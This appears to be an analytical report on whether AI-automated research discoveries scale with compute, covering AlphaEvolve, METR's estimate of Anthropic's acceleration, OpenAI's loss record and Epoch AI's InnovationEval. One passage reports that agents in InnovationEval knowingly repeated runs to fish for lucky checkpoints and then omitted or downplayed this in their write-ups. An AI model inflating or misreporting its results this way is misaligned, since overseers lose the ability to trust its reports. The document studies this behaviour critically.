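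AlphaEvolve's most interesting result may be a structure that mathematicians found by studying a program it wrote, which a count of broken records would not include. In October 2025, five mathematicians used it to look for large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain networks of card shuffles. According to Quanta Magazine, one of them noticed that the program became very short when the number of cards was a power of two. The group then studied it more closely and found that these networks contained huge many-dimensional cubes, which nobody had been looking for.

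### Why some finds lasted

These cases suggest that, with some exceptions, exactly checked results stay true and gains measured in short training runs often shrink. All the cap sets and multiplication methods remain valid. Lion's advantage in language modelling disappeared in larger tests, and AutoML-Zero's programs never got beyond toy problems.

Swish is an exception to the second half of the rule, because short training runs picked it out and it's still in use. It had advantages that most finds lack. It is a single line of code with at most one constant to set, so little in it could be fitted to the small network used in the search. Its developers tried it in many larger networks before publishing, with settings that favoured the baseline. People had also arrived at nearly the same function by other routes, which suggests it didn't depend on the details of one search. AutoAugment is a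 partial exception, since its gain was real but a random policy could match it.

FunSearch's packing rules are the opposite exception, because they were scored exactly but were not useful on new problems. A better rule is that a find lasts when the test used in the search measures what people want. A cap set with 512 points is itself the goal. A low loss after 20 minutes of training is only a sign of what might happen after a month, and a good score on a fixed set of packing problems is only a sign of how the rules might do on new ones.

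This may be why AlphaEvolve has found practical uses at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a change to the company's Spanner database that cut unnecessary storage writes by 20%, and a circuit design that went into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can measure such gains on the real system. However, the company chose which successes to list, and the list gives no failure rate. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians in the 67-problem study, told Quanta Magazine that AI's results in mathematics are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

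Under the better rule, ASI-Arch's designs belong in the same group as Lion, because people want a good large model and the search tested small ones. The comparison covers only seven well-known projects, all from Google or DeepMind, so it can't give a probability that the designs will hold up.

### Finds and compute in these projects

None of the seven projects plotted the number of discoveries against compute, though several measured something related. DeepMind's original AlphaEvolve paper shows a best-so-far curve, in which the average best score rises with the compute budget on two kinds of problem. FunSearch succeeded in four of 140 runs, which gives one point on a success curve.

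In the most direct test in their 67-problem study, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one autocorrelation problem with 2 to 20 parallel threads, repeating each set-up 10 to 100 times. With 20 threads, it beat the published record much sooner than with 2, but needed more calls to the language model in total. Since each thread makes calls at about the same rate, ten times as many threads must have cut the time by less than a factor of ten, so returns to extra hardware were falling on this problem.

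Working through many problems could still yield improvements at a steady rate as long as promising problems remained. The team started a new problem every day or two and improved on about a third of them, but the paper doesn't report how much compute each problem used.

The rate at which compute yields finds also depends heavily on the language model and the system around it. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce from the original AlphaEvolve paper, FunSearch used millions of samples from a small model and gained nothing from a larger one, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does benefit from better models. On the autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so it was cheaper overall. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate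 constructions. Forecasting finds from compute alone would have failed here, because the rate changed with each new system and each kind of problem.

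## Whether faster progress at AI companies confirms the claim

The companies that build the leading language models probably run more automated research than anyone else. In November 2026, new figures suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were both improving their models much faster than before. Both had also been giving more of their research work to AI, and some readers take the speed-up as confirmation that discoveries grow with compute. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly strong, but the speed-up is weak evidence for that claim, because the companies changed many things at once and have published little about their experiments.

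### Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

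Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

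Readers can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for judging a claim that discovery scales predictably with compute.

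The wording of the public evidence also matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against a simple link between compute and progress. But compute for research experiments is separate from training compute, and METR did not verify how Anthropic divides the two, so compute for experiments could still have contributed.

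The speed-up could also have come from one important method rather than a higher rate of discovery. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models drove that change. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, so a single new method can change the rate of progress as well as cause a one-time jump.

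A larger model may explain another part. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Both commenters worked from public charts, while METR saw internal data, so their explanations are possibilities to rule out rather than refutations. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

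### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's figures measure pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because a shared measure could help companies agree on safety standards, even though the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling 14% a year. If training compute had grown by the same factor every year, an ordinary scaling law would have predicted slightly smaller falls in loss each year, so steady compute growth alone can't explain the acceleration.

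The ratio of seven is large partly because the earlier progress was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. If the loss had fallen by 0.04 a year in that period instead of 0.022, the later rate would have been only about four times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Once the company fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and its unused compute in quick succession. Averaged over the two years before February 2026 and the nine months after it, the fitted loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate. On gw's account, much of the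 apparent acceleration is therefore a matter of when the gains arrived.

Changes in the training text could also have contributed. The test text is code, so adding more or better code to the training text could lower the loss without any new architecture or optimizer. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the amount of code as an example of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain, because the held-out sample is small and the newer models may divide text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is.

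Capability indexes do not show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not mean a sevenfold change in the rate of useful discoveries. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests that the 2026 fall in loss was not already that burst.

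### Why the causes are hard to separate

Several possible causes of faster progress increased at the same time at both companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

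Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more researchers, more experiments and larger training runs.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose a company uses 1 million GPU-hours for experiments in its first year, 4 million in its second and 16 million in its third. The research skill of its AI also doubles each year, and the number of new findings it adopts rises from 10 to 40 to 160. Two different rules fit these numbers exactly:

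findings = 10 × compute

findings = 10 × √compute × skill

The table shows what each rule predicts if only one of the two inputs grows in the fourth year.

| Year | Compute (millions of GPU-hours) | AI skill | Findings under the first rule | Findings under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 160 | 160 |
| 4, with more compute only | 64 | 4 | 640 | 320 |
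| 4, with better AI only | 16 | 8 | 160 | 320 |

Under the first rule, the company should buy chips, because better AI adds nothing. Under the second, quadrupling the compute only doubles the findings, and doubling the AI's skill has the same effect. The first three years cannot show which rule is right, and neither could ten more years of the same pattern, because skill always equals the square root of compute. Only a period in which one input changed without the other could show which rule is right.

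Real companies are harder to study than the invented one because their staff numbers and training compute change too. Their charts also show capability or loss, while the invented company counts findings. One major finding, such as reasoning training, can raise a capability index more than a hundred small ones can. Progress can therefore speed up whether the discovery rate rises in proportion to compute, rises more slowly, or does not rise at all.

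### When agents attempt a whole project

Tests that give an AI agent a research project and a fixed budget avoid some of these problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI then compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

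On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from lucky results in repeated runs. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from methods already in Sol's knowledge. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

ASI-Arch reported about one discovery per 190 GPU-hours, a rate that would yield 16 discoveries on the same budget. The tasks differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the systems. But the comparison shows how much the apparent return on compute depends on whether a discovery has to beat a fixed baseline or match a good human method.

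The agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. If a company counted discoveries from such write-ups, extra compute could raise the count just by allowing more repeats, and so more lucky results.

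Newer models did better, although the test no longer cleanly measured their ability to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 also knew of the method, but gave up on it after several failed experiments. Epoch AI concludes that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

InnovationEval covers one research problem, and SDPO is a hard standard because it is a published success. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably fail to match it too. The test also used only one compute budget, so it can't show whether 30,000 GPU-hours would have helped.

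Kirgis and colleagues tested a different part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions from unpublished projects, and the agents did all the engineering themselves. The projects' original authors rejected both results. This suggests that competent engineering is not enough to produce good research, but two cases are weak evidence. Even if authors would accept such work half the time, they would reject both results one time in four.

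### Which part of research sets the pace

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at the companies. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The disagreement is over how large the speed-up can get while people are still responsible for the rest of the work.

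On the more optimistic reading, scored searches are the part of AI research that matters most. Much of the work is trying a change and checking a number, and AI can do a lot of that even if it never has an original idea. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han mention researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could find many improvements to data simply by testing different data. They also warn that data quality may matter less in large models.

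Two other findings give reason to expect further gains. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best recent model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

On the other reading, progress depends mainly on choosing a worthwhile question and judging whether the answer is right. The rejected projects in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fit this view. The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval do too, because people had to check everything. Kwa argues that a large increase in how much code a company writes doesn't necessarily bring an equal increase in research. METR's twofold estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where automated search should do best.

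A simple formula shows how both readings can fit the same speed-up. If scored work takes up a share f of a project and AI makes that work s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The shares and speeds in this table are invented.

| Reading | Scored share of the work | Speed-up of scored work | Speed-up of the project | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
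| Scored search matters most | 90% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Questions and judgment set the pace | 60% | 10 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

In the first case, better AI could still make research more than four times as fast as it is now. In the second, most of the possible gain has already happened, unless AI also gets better at judgment. More compute for scored searches would bring little in that case, even if each search produced findings in exact proportion to its compute. InnovationEval does not fit either case well, because the agents did badly even though they already had a question and a score.

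### Records that could separate the explanations

The companies already have much of the information needed to choose between these accounts. The most useful records would be:

- every experiment, including failures, with its compute, its date and whether a person or an AI proposed it
- every change adopted in a released model, with its measured gain at full size and the experiments that led to it
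- spending on staff, on compute for experiments and on compute for running AI researchers, listed separately
- the hours people spent choosing projects and checking results
- the loss of each model plotted against its training compute as well as its date

The first two would show whether more experiments led to more changes that a company kept. A search can succeed in thousands of small tests without improving a released model, so the number of adopted changes is a much better measure than the number of successes in small tests, as long as near-duplicates are counted only once.

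Chan and colleagues ask for the division of spending because researchers need it to estimate the returns to research effort. Those returns determine whether progress would speed up or fade once AI did all the research. They also want companies to report how much a shortage of compute limits progress, and they describe the existing evidence on this as mixed. The limited data suggest that AI could not keep accelerating its own progress through software alone if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already use small experiments to predict some results at larger scales, and further research might improve those predictions.

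Raschka wants to see OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of time on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, is also plotted against time. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) would also test new algorithms at the previous year's compute, because some methods help more in larger training runs.

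Detailed records are better evidence than staff opinions. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Companies may object that publishing the records would help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. They could delay publication by a year, or give the full records to independent auditors, who would publish only the totals.

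Even with complete records, a company could not fully separate the effects of compute and better AI if both kept growing together. It could solve this by randomly assigning some of its experiment compute. Suppose it gave 20 randomly chosen teams twice their usual compute for a few months, while 20 similar teams kept their usual amount and used the same AI. If the second group produced 80 adopted changes, the first should produce about 160 if findings are proportional to compute, and about 113 if they grow with its square root. Chance would seldom hide a difference that large, unless a few unusually productive teams accounted for most of the changes.
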